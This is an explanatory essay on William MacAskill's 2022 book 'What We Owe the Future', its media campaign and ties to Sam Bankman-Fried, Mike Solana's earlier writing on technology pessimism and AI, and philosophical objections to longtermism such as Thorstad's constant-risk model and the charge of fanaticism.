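# Mike Solana on longtermism and Will MacAskill before the FTX collapse

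## MacAskill's book and its publicity campaign in 2022

Basic Books published *What We Owe the Future*, by the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, in the United States on 16 August 2022. MacAskill, an associate professor at the University of Oxford, argues in the book for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The book became a best-seller, and the publicity around it brought longtermism from academic philosophy into newspapers, podcasts and the technology industry.

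All this happened before 8 November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX stopped customer withdrawals. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major funder of longtermist work. Mike Solana, the founder and editor of Pirate Wires and chief marketing officer of the venture firm Founders Fund, would have made any comments on longtermism before that date without knowing about the collapse.

### Effective altruism and the turn to the long term

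Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then do it. It dates from the late 2000s and owes much to a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. If you would ruin an expensive suit to pull a drowning child out of a river, Singer asked, why not give the price of the suit to a charity that can save a child's life abroad? Effective altruists also asked which charity saves the most lives for the money, and their standard answer was mosquito nets. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), the charity evaluator GiveWell calculated that the more than $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medication in 2021 saved over 36,000 lives, or roughly $5,200 a life.

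MacAskill co-founded three of the movement's institutions, according to the notes to his August interview on the podcaster Tim Ferriss's site, tim.blog (2022). They are Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate; the Centre for Effective Altruism; and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing a career. Some of that advice concerned "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to give the pay away.

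Over the following decade, many members moved from global poverty towards existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Under this definition, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. By 2022, MIT Technology Review reported, a growing number of effective altruists ranked artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics above bed nets. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had by then directed $260 million to work on risks from advanced AI.

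MacAskill came to longtermism slowly. In *The Case for Longtermism*, his August 2022 New York Times essay, he recalled that the idea of improving the lives of unknown future people had at first left him cold.

MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017, according to Steele (2022), in *Longtermism*. The version that readers met in 2022 makes the long-term future *a* key moral priority, while what MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves call strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. In *Selling "longtermism"*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2022), a fierce critic of the movement, discussed a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill had weighed a modest definition against a more demanding one. Torres reported that MacAskill thought the demanding view probably right but preferred the modest wording, partly because it appealed to more of the public and to decision-makers. Torres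 calls this marketing, and it was, but MacAskill gave his reasons openly. He also had a substantive reason, which was that most of what he hoped for would follow even if the public treated the long run as just one important priority among others.

### The argument of the book

MacAskill's case has three premises: future people count morally, there could be very many of them, and we can affect how their lives go. Episode *#136* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (2022) explained that we may also influence *whether* future people exist, a point the short version omits.

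To support the first premise, MacAskill asks the reader to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail, where a child will one day cut herself on the shards. The reason to clear them up is the same whether she does so next week or in a century. He claims only that future people matter significantly, not that everyone, present or future, has an equal claim on us. He allows that we may favour family and friends, and that we may owe something to contemporaries whose work benefits us.

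The second premise is that there could be a vast number of future people. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasted that long at its present population, eighty trillion people would be still to come, ten thousand for each person now alive. The Earth should stay habitable for much longer, perhaps five hundred million years, but nobody knows whether humanity will survive that long. MacAskill deals with this uncertainty by using expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On this method, a small chance of a very long future can outweigh a large chance of a short one. A 10 per cent chance of surviving for five hundred million years adds fifty million years to humanity's life expectancy, even if the other 90 per cent adds almost nothing.

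MacAskill admits that he had the most trouble with the third premise, that people today can do something for future generations. He argues that they can because the present is unusual. The world economy now doubles about every nineteen years, whereas before the Industrial Revolution it took centuries. Growth this fast cannot last long. At 2 per cent a year, output in ten thousand years would be about 10⁸⁶ times today's, and there are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth. The period of rapid change is therefore brief by the standards of a species, and it is also when people have invented nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Choices made during this period may determine what the world is like long after it ends.

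MacAskill describes two ways to improve the future. People can ensure that civilisation survives, which increases the amount of future life, and they can change civilisation's direction, which improves the quality of that life.

The case for putting humanity's survival first comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which the blogger Scott Alexander retold in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. The puzzle compares peace, a war that kills nine billion of the world's ten billion people, and a war that kills all ten billion. Most people think going from peace to the first war is a greater loss than going from the first war to the second, because it adds nine billion deaths rather than one billion. Parfit thought the opposite, because the second war also prevents all future generations from existing.

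MacAskill thinks civilisation is resilient and extinction would be hard to bring about. He points to Hiroshima, where some districts had power again within a day of the bomb and streetcars were running within three days. He thinks survivors of even a very large catastrophe would probably rebuild, although he worries that they would lack the easily mined coal that fuelled the first Industrial Revolution. He is most worried about engineered pathogens and AI systems that escape human control. In the Times essay he also cited his colleague Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within the next century.

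Stagnation, in the book's sense, is a long halt in technological and economic progress. MacAskill favours growth, and he thinks a permanent halt unlikely but one of hundreds or thousands of years quite possible, since new ideas are becoming harder to find and birth rates are falling. He worries partly about poverty, but also that a society stuck at today's level of technology would have the means to destroy itself without good defences, and would run that risk every century. If the risk were 1 per cent per century, to take an invented figure, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries would be about 37 per cent. In his argument, stagnation matters chiefly because it makes extinction or collapse more likely, and because worse values might guide whatever society came after it, so MIT Technology Review overstated his view when it wrote that he deems stagnation as dire as extinction.

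Changing civilisation's direction is harder to picture, so MacAskill turns to historical examples. His main one is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks economic forces alone would not have brought about. Britain's slave colonies were highly profitable when Parliament abolished slavery, and compensating the slave owners cost £20 million, about 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending. A campaign begun by a few Quakers changed what most of the world considers tolerable. MacAskill acknowledges that historians still dispute how much of this change the campaigners caused.

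The same malleability creates a risk that MacAskill calls value lock-in, in which a single set of values becomes entrenched for an extremely long time. Confucianism remained dominant in China for well over a thousand years, and AI could make such dominance last far longer. The economist Robin Hanson collected the book's reasons for this on publication day in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Rulers could give AI systems goals close to their own, and those goals could outlast them because software does not age and can be copied exactly. If one such power also eliminated its rivals, nothing would be left to dislodge it. MacAskill therefore wants societies to keep their options open, experiment politically, and make as much moral progress as they can before any lock-in.

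MacAskill's practical advice is less exotic than the premises. He recommends clean energy, monitoring wastewater for new viruses, better protective equipment, research on the inner workings of AI systems, and above all a careful choice of career. He denied that this means sacrificing the present, and said the best ways to help present and future people overlap to a remarkable degree.

### The campaign

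The publicity started months before publication. Alexander recalled in Astral Codex Ten that leaders of the movement had asked supporters in March to pre-order the book. On 7 July, the economist Tyler Cowen recorded his interview for Conversations with Tyler, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022). Most of the coverage arrived within two weeks in August. Ferriss released his episode on 2 August. The New York Times published MacAskill's essay online on 5 August and on the front of that weekend's Sunday Opinion section, a placement that Robert Wright remarked on in Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism*. The New Yorker published a long profile by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, "The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism", on 8 August. Ezra Klein's interview came out on 9 August and Time's cover story on 10 August. Foreign Affairs ran an essay by MacAskill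 on 11 August. On 14 August, Sam Harris released Making Sense's *How Much Does the Future Matter?* (2022), in which he and MacAskill also discussed criticism of effective altruism and the problems of reasoning from expected value. The book went on sale on 16 August.

Elon Musk promoted the book in a single Twitter post on 2 August, sharing a notice of it with the words "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy," as quoted by the Daily Times of Pakistan. The post may have mattered more to people in technology than any review. It also linked MacAskill's name to Musk's, and by October MacAskill had expressed concern that people were conflating his philosophy with Musk's worldview, MIT Technology Review reported.

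Reviewers disagreed about the book. Oliver Burkeman praised it warmly in The Guardian on 25 August, and a day later Barton Swaim wrote in The Wall Street Journal that MacAskill owed his readers an apology.

Two writers wrote about the campaign itself. Alexander, who is friendly to effective altruism, opened his review in Astral Codex Ten with an academic's advice that a book is really an excuse for a public relations campaign. He joked that by that measure MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare. He attributed the coverage to a well-funded and well-organised movement that had decided to make longtermism famous and had succeeded. Torres, who is hostile to the movement, described much the same thing in Salon on 10 September, calling it a "media blitz" that followed years of quieter efforts to influence governments and billionaires. Their agreement, despite their opposing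 views of the movement, is decent evidence that its members planned the campaign, and Alexander had received the pre-order request himself. It is weaker evidence about why editors covered the book, since they may simply have found it interesting.

### Bankman-Fried, MacAskill and the message to Musk

Bankman-Fried publicly supported longtermism in the summer of 2022. He described himself as earning to give, said he had founded FTX to give away nearly all the proceeds, and planned to donate up to $1 billion by the end of the year. Early in 2022 he set up the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns. It had made 262 grants and investments by June, according to MIT Technology Review. A political action committee he established had also spent $11 million backing Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran on pandemic preparedness and lost a Democratic congressional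 primary in Oregon. The MIT Technology Review article also questioned whether the wealthy should decide where such money goes when some crypto executives might be extracting it from employees or the public, though this was a doubt about the industry and not a warning about FTX.

MacAskill's own tie to Bankman-Fried became much more visible at the end of September, when Musk's private messages appeared in court papers from Twitter's lawsuit to make him complete his purchase of the company. In one dated 29 March 2022, MacAskill wrote that he had seen Musk's poll about Twitter and free speech, and that his "collaborator" Bankman-Fried had for some time been potentially interested in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world". MacAskill suggested a joint effort.

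Business Insider's *Text messages reveal Sam Bankman-Fried's guru told Elon Musk the crypto billionaire* (2022) reported that when Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had huge amounts of money, MacAskill put his fortune at about $24 billion. Press accounts of the sum on offer differ. Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) reported that $1 billion to $3 billion would "be easy" and that Bankman-Fried could manage up to $8 billion without outside financing, whereas Bove's *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (2022) gave a headline figure of $15 billion. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure included borrowed or partners' money.

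Nothing came of the introduction. Michael Grimes, a banker at Morgan Stanley, followed up on it in April and told Musk that Bankman-Fried would commit $5 billion, but Musk did not want what he called "a laborious blockchain debate". According to Axios, the two men eventually spoke by phone, and Bankman-Fried then withdrew.

The date the texts became public matters more here than the failed deal. Business Insider published them on the afternoon of 29 September in New York (early on 30 September in India), six months after MacAskill sent his message and forty days before FTX stopped withdrawals. A commentator writing in August could have known that Bankman-Fried was paying for longtermist projects, but could not have known from these papers that MacAskill had tried to bring him into the purchase of Twitter. Anyone who followed the lawsuit could have known about that attempt from October onwards.

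## What Solana said, and when

Web searches have turned up no remark by Mike Solana about longtermism, effective altruism, MacAskill or existential risk between August and 8 November 2022, the day FTX stopped withdrawals. He may have made one, because the searches missed some issues of Pirate Wires, some of his Twitter posts and some of his interviews, including one that the investor Anthony Pompliano posted on 4 August. Without a dated text, nobody can attribute a position on MacAskill's book to him.

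He did write about related subjects, mostly before the book came out.

### His work and views before August 2022

Solana earned an English degree from Boston University in 2007 and later joined Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. He contributed to Thiel's book *Zero to One*, according to the episode notes of the podcast Pod of Jake. By mid-2022 he was a vice president in charge of the firm's branding. Suderman (2022) explained in *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes* that this meant attracting young investors and companies. Solana also ran Hereticon, a conference for ideas outside the mainstream, and had been writing Pirate Wires since 2020. Suderman described him as an outspoken critic of moralizing, pessimistic journalism about technology.

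Solana had been complaining about pessimism for years. In August 2014 he published "Stop Writing Dystopian Sci-Fi—It's Making Us All Fear Technology" in Wired. Later he made a podcast, Anatomy of Next, whose first season challenged science fiction's frightening stories about nuclear power, biotechnology and artificial intelligence, and offered more hopeful ones.

In *Mike Solana on tech and its critics*, an interview Works in Progress published on 19 October 2020, he explained where he thought the pessimism came from. He said people imagine dangers more readily than rewards, which makes sense for a species that had to survive. Screenwriters also need to put their characters in danger to keep a plot moving, because a world where everyone is happy gives them no story. He didn't accuse the writers of hating the industry. He also thought people had become more averse to risk, perhaps more than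 ever, partly because they were so comfortable and safe. He described a "weird dark fantasy" in which people stop ageing, so that only accidents can kill them, and become too frightened to leave the house. He wasn't sure this would happen, and he thought immortality was worth pursuing anyway.

Solana came closest to longtermism in the interview when he talked about space. He called bringing life into the universe "the ultimate human purpose". He said the sun will die one day, and humans are the only species that can keep the only known life from dying with it. MacAskill also cares about the very distant future, but he starts from what we owe the people who will live in it. Solana talked about an urge to explore that he believes is deeply ingrained in us, and about why a rocket launch moves almost everyone who sees it. He didn't discuss whether preventing extinction should take priority over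 other good causes, or how much anyone should spend on it.

He had written about the fear of extinction more directly in a 2018 essay on superintelligence, which opens, "I don't fear artificial intelligence, I fear people who fear artificial intelligence." Solana considers a conscious machine that learns to make itself smarter, faster and faster, until no human can follow its thinking. A dog can't understand its owner's motives, he argues, and the gap between us and such a machine would be far wider. Because the only mind any of us knows from the inside is our own, he says, we imagine the machine as a more powerful version of ourselves. He compares this to an inkblot test, in which a patient's description reveals more about the patient than about the ink. So someone who pictures a monster, in his view, is probably afraid of "something exactly like you".

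Solana made an exception for people who hadn't thought much about the question and had picked up their fear from their neighbours or from a press that profits from horror stories. He was more suspicious of those who had thought about it deeply enough to write a screenplay or a book, or to start a company. He republished the essay one Christmas, probably in 2021, with a note recalling how ambitious conversations in the technology industry used to be. He evidently still thought it worth reading not long before MacAskill's book appeared. But the essay is about why people expect a superintelligent machine to be hostile, and it doesn't mention effective altruists or discuss the argument from expected value.

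The closest Solana comes to discussing moral authority is in a Pirate Wires essay from about 2021 on a campaign against the newsletter company Substack. Activists had accused Substack of paying bigots to write for it. Solana said the accusation was false and that the activists were using the language of justice and morality for what was really "a stick up for cash". He thought they wanted platforms to subsidise writing that few people would pay for, remove writers the activists disliked, and hire activists as moderators.

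Solana was attacking people who, in his view, wanted the money for themselves. His criticism doesn't extend to effective altruism just because that movement also made moral claims and handled a lot of money. Someone who gives away a tenth of their salary to buy mosquito nets is doing something quite different, and Solana would have needed another argument to object to it.

### August to November 2022

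On 25 August, nine days after MacAskill's book went on sale and during the campaign for it, Solana (2022) sent out a short bonus issue of Pirate Wires about student debt. He complained that the United States was giving $300 billion to the college administrators he held responsible for the debt crisis, and said he would rather end the crisis.

The other piece, "Demonic", is more relevant because it is about artificial intelligence, one of the dangers that worried MacAskill most. Pirate Wires lists it as issue 78, dated 21 September. Solana starts with a story that had spread on Twitter. A user named Supercomposite had asked an image generator for the picture least like a description she gave it, then did the same with the result, and got a haunted-looking woman with sunken eyes. She gave the figure a demonic name and kept finding more images of her. Solana noted that a technology only a few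 months into popular use already had its own horror stories, and he took this as a sign that people were both excited and afraid.

In the Pirate Wires essay, Solana is himself excited about the technology. He calls it a historic breakthrough and expects it to bring the biggest change since the invention of the internet. He thinks that if he trained a language model on everything he has written, he could produce in an hour what used to take him ten or twelve. He also thinks comic-book writers who can't draw would be able to illustrate their own stories, and viewers could have new seasons of a favourite show made to their taste.

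He also had worries, all about creative work. One was whether companies owed anything to the artists whose pictures they had used to train their models. Engineers tended to reply that human artists copy each other too. Solana understood the point but asked how, in that case, anyone had ever made original art.

His larger worry was that culture would stop developing. A model can produce adequate work for at most a thousandth of what a person charges, so talented people will stop entering the field. The models will then keep producing art based on work from the decades when people were still paid to make new things. He compared the result to *The Matrix*, in which people live in a simulation that keeps repeating 1999. He admitted that the loss of a future that never happens is hard to measure, but he still thought it was a problem. He ended by praising the engineers and recommending "some caution".

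This resembles MacAskill's worries about stagnation and value lock-in, since all three involve a civilisation that stops changing. But MacAskill was thinking of technology and political power, while Solana worried that nobody would earn a living by making new art. He doesn't mention MacAskill, longtermism or human extinction in the essay, so it can't be read as a reply to the book.

The call for caution also doesn't mean that Solana had changed his mind since 2018. His earlier essay was about a conscious machine that could improve itself, and it explicitly excluded the everyday software that people were already calling artificial intelligence. "Demonic" is about image generators and what they might do to artists. In it, Solana says he has avoided firm opinions on AI because "I'm still not sure how to think about it all", which suggests he had no settled view of AI risk in the autumn of 2022.

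### After the collapse

FTX's collapse gave critics of effective altruism a new argument. On 14 November, Kahn (2022) reported in Fortune that it had wiped out billions of dollars meant for good causes and had called into question the philosophy behind Bankman-Fried's giving. Comparing Solana's criticisms of the movement from before and after the collapse would show which ones depended on the scandal, but the searches found no dated remarks by him from either period.

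The Pirate Wires index lists a mocking essay about a small group of people in the Bay Area who believe AI will soon kill everyone. The listing gives no author or date, but the essay is among the site's twelve latest posts, so it appeared several years after MacAskill's book. Even if Solana wrote it, it would not be evidence of what he thought of longtermism in 2022.

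## The objections and the replies to them

Nothing by Solana against longtermism has turned up, so the objections here come from other critics. Some reject the priority that longtermists give to preventing extinction. Some, often the same people, ask what entitles a small movement to set moral priorities for everyone else.

### Putting survival first

If future people count and there may be a great many of them, extinction would be an enormous loss, and even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth a lot. On MacAskill's figure of 80 trillion people still to come, cutting the risk by one in a million would save 80 million expected lives.

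One objection is that it doesn't matter whether future people ever exist. *Defective Altruism*, published in the socialist magazine Current Affairs in September 2022, argues that it matters more that existing people have good lives than that humanity lasts forever, and that it would be fine to leave the planet to the manatees. MacAskill had answered this kind of objection in July, in his interview with Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He said that any moral theory has to decide when it is good to bring a happy life into existence, and that philosophers have proved that every answer has consequences most people find hard to accept. The one he finds least bad is the "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten trillion people living in bliss. He is right that every answer has unwelcome consequences, but that doesn't make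 his own the least bad.

In "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad gives a different reply, which grants that future people count. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that every century it survives is equally valuable. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, and adding up those chances over all future centuries gives the expected number of centuries humanity will survive, (1 − r)/r. If r is one in six, that number is five. If this century's risk were removed completely, humanity would be certain to survive the century and would then face the same odds as before, so the expected number would rise from five to six. The gain is one century whatever the value of r. If r is 1 per cent, for example, the expected number rises from 99 to 100.

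This is awkward for anyone who thinks the risk is high, because if it is high in every century, there is not much future to save. The table shows the value of the same one-in-a-million reduction under four assumptions, counting eight billion lives per century. The last column shows the most the reduction could cost while saving lives as cheaply as malaria nets and medication do, at about $5,200 a life.

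| Assumption | Expected lives saved | Highest competitive cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8,000 | $42 million |
| Risk of one in six every century | 48,000 | $250 million |
| Risk of 1 per cent every century | 800,000 | $4.2 billion |
| Eighty trillion people still to come | 80 million | $416 billion |

Even someone who ignores future people therefore has some reason to pay for protection against extinction. The effect of that spending is hard to measure. GiveWell can estimate deaths from malaria, but nobody can check whether a laboratory that monitors wastewater has cut the risk of extinction by one in a million or one in a billion. If the reduction is one in a billion, the 8,000 lives in the first row become eight.

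The figure of eighty trillion also depends on an assumption about extinction risk. A species that lasts a million years on average has a risk of about one in 10,000 per century, far below the one in six that MacAskill quoted from Toby Ord for the coming century. Both numbers can be right only if the risk falls sharply and stays low, an idea philosophers call the "time of perils". If the one-in-six danger ends after this century, and humanity can then expect another 10,000 centuries, removing this century's risk adds about 1,670 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the danger lasts for ten centuries, the gain is about 320. If it lasts for fifty, the gain is little more than one, because humanity would almost certainly die out in one of the others.

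Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a fall. Longtermists hope that people will settle other planets, spend more on safety as they grow richer, or become wiser, but new technologies may keep bringing new dangers. A longtermist can answer that certainty isn't necessary, since even a one-in-ten chance that the danger ends after this century would make removing it worth about 167 centuries. That is a fair answer if there is a reason to say one in ten rather than one in ten thousand. Thorstad's own assumption of a constant risk is no better supported as a forecast. But he has shown that a large future population doesn't by itself justify putting survival first, because the case also depends on a prediction about safety many centuries from now.

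MacAskill himself has since put somewhat less emphasis on survival. In "Better Futures", a series of essays published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, he treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers: the chance that humanity survives, and how good the future is if it does, compared with the best it could achieve. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent but the future would be only a tenth as good as it could be, the product is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.1, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill thinks a future that most people today would call a utopia could still lose most of its potential value through one serious moral mistake.

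This doesn't settle where the next dollar should go, because improving the distant future may be much harder than preventing a pandemic. Improving the distant future also depends more on somebody's judgement of what a good future is. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree about which values should guide a civilisation that survives.

Critics also worry about what longtermism means for people alive now. Current Affairs quotes a paper in which MacAskill and Hilary Greaves wrote that, in evaluating actions, we can often ignore their effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. In his Times essay, MacAskill argued that the interests of present and future people often overlap. He wrote that pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people a year, so abandoning them helps both groups, and he made the same claim for preventing pandemics, controlling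 AI and reducing the danger of nuclear war. But 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, put extreme climate change and nuclear security in its second tier of priorities, according to Current Affairs. One of its reasons was that the world already spends more than $640 billion a year on the climate. So the interests do overlap, but that doesn't tell a donor which project to choose when there is only enough money for one.

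### Whether a technological optimist must reject the book

An optimist about technology might suspect that putting survival first means slowing invention. MacAskill's chapter on stagnation counts against this, since he thinks a long halt in progress would itself be dangerous. He told Cowen that growth still isn't his first priority because it must eventually level off. Speeding it up brings the benefits sooner but doesn't change the level it finally reaches, whereas the effects of extinction or value lock-in are permanent.

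Cowen replied that growth also protects against extinction, because countries with poor growth records lack institutions that could fight off a serious threat. MacAskill agreed with much of this. He said that innovation, democracy, liberalism and trust have served people well for two hundred years, and that at some point it makes sense just to push for more of them. He compared looking for more specific ways to help the distant future to trying to beat the market, and thought longtermists could probably succeed.

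MacAskill's advice to lawyers gives a better idea of what he would restrict. When Cowen asked whom a public-spirited lawyer should sue, MacAskill suggested people doing dangerous biotechnology research, and then patent trolls, because the trolls slow innovation.

Thorstad's model gives an optimist another reason to take the book seriously. The stagnant society that MacAskill fears is roughly Thorstad's constant-risk world, where eliminating one century's risk achieves little. Permanently halving the risk in every century, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, achieves far more, because it raises humanity's expected future from 99 centuries to 199. Better vaccines, protective equipment and institutions could help to do that. MacAskill's own argument therefore depends on technological progress.

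MacAskill also sees a moral case for settling space, which Current Affairs compares to Manifest Destiny. Here he is closer to Solana, who in 2020 called bringing life into the universe humanity's ultimate purpose, than to his critics on the left. An optimist can accept all of this and still disagree with him about a particular restriction, such as one on AI or on research with viruses. They would then be arguing about how dangerous the technology is and whether the restriction would work, and being in favour of progress wouldn't settle either question.

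### How far to follow the arithmetic

Multiplying very small probabilities by very large numbers can justify almost any conclusion. The Intercept (2022) mocked this reasoning in August, quoting an estimate that the future could contain at least 10³⁴ years of human life. At a hundred years each, that is 10³² lives, so reducing risk by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth a trillion lives. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else.

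MacAskill told Cowen that he doesn't follow expected-value reasoning all the way to its conclusions. By that reasoning, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a God who could create infinite value would give serving that God infinite expected value, which would outweigh anything finite. He called the series of steps that leads there "the train to crazy town" and said he gets off before that stop. Cowen asked why he didn't get off much earlier. Cowen thinks utilitarian reasoning works for questions such as rent control but fails when people apply it to the whole of nature or the universe.

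MacAskill thought it would be arbitrary to stop at a particular number of people. If it is right to save ten people rather than one, it is hard to see why the same reasoning should fail at a thousand or a billion. He suspected that the problem was how expected value handles very low probabilities. That is a reasonable diagnosis, though he had no rule for deciding which probabilities are too low and admitted that the choice was hard. Cowen pointed out that the repugnant conclusion is also hard to accept, and it doesn't involve probabilities.

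Cowen and MacAskill also discussed a bet Cowen had once put to Bankman-Fried. A demon offers a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything in the world and its future, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it all. The expected value is 1.02 times what exists now, and Bankman-Fried said he would take the bet. MacAskill's intuition was to refuse, and he said that giving weight to several moral views would at least make him demand better odds. Cowen then raised the chance of doubling to 90 per cent but repeated the bet two hundred times. The expected value grows with every round, but the chance of surviving them all is less than one in a billion. MacAskill conceded that this was still a problem, and said that any position on such bets probably has implausible consequences.

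None of this makes it fanatical to work on pandemics or AI. MacAskill noted that a voter may have good reason to vote despite having only a tiny chance of deciding the election. Similarly, a donor may have good reason to make a small contribution towards reducing a substantial risk. The charge of fanaticism is fair when the risk is speculative and only the size of the future makes it look important. Current Affairs put AI in this category and complained of "made-up meaningless probabilities". Its writer scoffed at 80,000 Hours for citing computers' improving ability to draw cats in hoodies as a warning. That confidence now looks misplaced, but it is still reasonable to demand reasons for the probabilities.

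The demon's bet also raises a question of consent that arithmetic can't answer, because whoever accepts it gambles with everyone else's life without their agreement.

### What the name implies

Current Affairs begins its attack with the movement's name. The writer asks what the rest of us are if some people are effective altruists, suggests that the name is equivalent to "Better And Smarter People Movement", and recalls that the founders, apparently joking, used "Super Hardcore Do-Gooders" as a placeholder. The writer is a socialist, which shows that people who don't share the technology industry's politics can also find the name smug.

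The argument is weak because a name can describe what people are trying to do without claiming that they have succeeded or that nobody else is trying. The essay's subtitle calls socialism the most effective altruism, so the writer accepts ranking ways of doing good and disagrees only about which is best.

The way some members talked to other people is better evidence. The writer remembers a graduate student telling a law student not to become a public defender. He argued that someone else would do that job if she turned it down, but whoever took her place at a corporate law firm probably wouldn't give the salary away. On this reasoning, choosing to defend the poor was practically the same as murdering the people her donations could have saved. When she got angry, he took it as a sign that she couldn't face the logic.

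The graduate student's argument is flawed because the next public defender may be worse at the job. MacAskill himself gave a talk called "Want an ethical career? Become a banker", and later admitted that it may have been a mistake to give such arguments so much prominence. One rude graduate student doesn't discredit a movement, but his behavior shows how easily people can move from calculating the value of a career to judging someone's character.

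### Speaking for people who cannot answer

Critics say a small group has appointed itself to represent future people, who can't vote, complain or correct their representatives. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told Current Affairs that effective altruists tell the privileged that saving humanity means listening to the privileged. The magazine's essay also notes that 80,000 Hours ranked "building effective altruism" among its highest priorities, above preventing war between great powers, and calls this a moral pyramid scheme.

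Future people can't consent to others speaking for them, but somebody still has to consider them. Governments already make decisions for them when they bury nuclear waste or borrow money, and parents decide for children who are too young to be asked. The lack of consent therefore can't justify ignoring future people, though it is a reason for anyone who speaks for them to be modest, which MacAskill discusses at some length.

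MacAskill told Cowen that he isn't a utilitarian, although utilitarianism is the view he is most inclined to defend in seminars. He gives some credence to several moral theories and looks for a compromise between them. For example, Cowen asked whether he would side with humans or intelligent aliens. MacAskill takes seriously one theory that gives humans no special weight and another that favours them, so he would lean towards humans, but not by 10,000 to one. When Cowen asked whether effective altruists should oppose abortion, since they value additional happy lives, MacAskill said that thinking it good to give to charity is very different from locking up people who don't.

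MacAskill also expects to be wrong about a lot. John Stuart Mill wanted to keep coal in the ground for future generations because he thought it would soon run out, and MacAskill thinks it quite likely that people in a hundred years will see today's worries about AI and bioweapons the way we see Mill's about coal. *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) lists the three best arguments against longtermism among the subjects he discussed with them.

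The danger of value lock-in gives MacAskill another reason for restraint. In a passage that Schliesser (2022) quotes in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, he compares history to molten glass. Society can still take many shapes, but at some point the glass may set. Someone who believes this should be wary of fixing anything permanently, including their own values. MacAskill gave Cowen the small example of ScotsCare, a charity founded in the seventeenth century to help poor Scots in London, whose mission makes less sense today.

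But MacAskill and his movement apply all these safeguards themselves. He decides which moral theories to include and how much weight each one gets, and the people affected have no vote. He also gave a strong example of what the critics fear when he told Cowen that a world government might form within our lifetimes, and that a few "weird lawyers" could have enormous influence by working on its constitution before anyone else does.

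MacAskill also defends weirdness. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes his praise of Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery when most people thought him a crank. "We should aspire to be weirdos like him," MacAskill writes. He is right that moral progress often begins with people whom everyone else mocks, but most people who are mocked don't turn out to be moral pioneers. Lay also spoke for enslaved people who could and did say that they wanted to be free, whereas nobody can ask people a million years from now whether they approve of MacAskill's priorities. Effective altruists themselves disagree about those priorities. Piper (2022), in *What We Owe The Future*, a review that shares its title with the book, called his views eccentric even within the movement he helped to found.

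### Money and publicity

Lay had very little financial backing. By 2022, according to Current Affairs, donors had committed $46 billion to effective altruist causes, and most of it appeared to be pledges from a few billionaires. The magazine would rather have governments tax the rich and spend the money. That would give voters some control, though future people would have no more say than before.

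Publicizing an idea doesn't mean the public has consented to it, and someone who buys a book hasn't agreed to what it says. But campaigners without money also try to change minds by persuading people in public, and readers remain free to disagree. The complaint is stronger when the money goes into politics. Even there, Oregon voters were free to reject Carrick Flynn, the candidate Bankman-Fried had backed, and chose Andrea Salinas, a more experienced politician, as MIT Technology Review reported.

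Nobody outside the movement had a comparable say over its grants. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in Radical Philosophy after FTX collapsed, reports that the FTX Future Fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy. MacAskill had co-founded the centre and advised both Longview and the Future Fund. The arrangement would have deserved outside scrutiny even if all the money had been honestly earned, though he may have thought, perhaps rightly, that these were the best uses of it.
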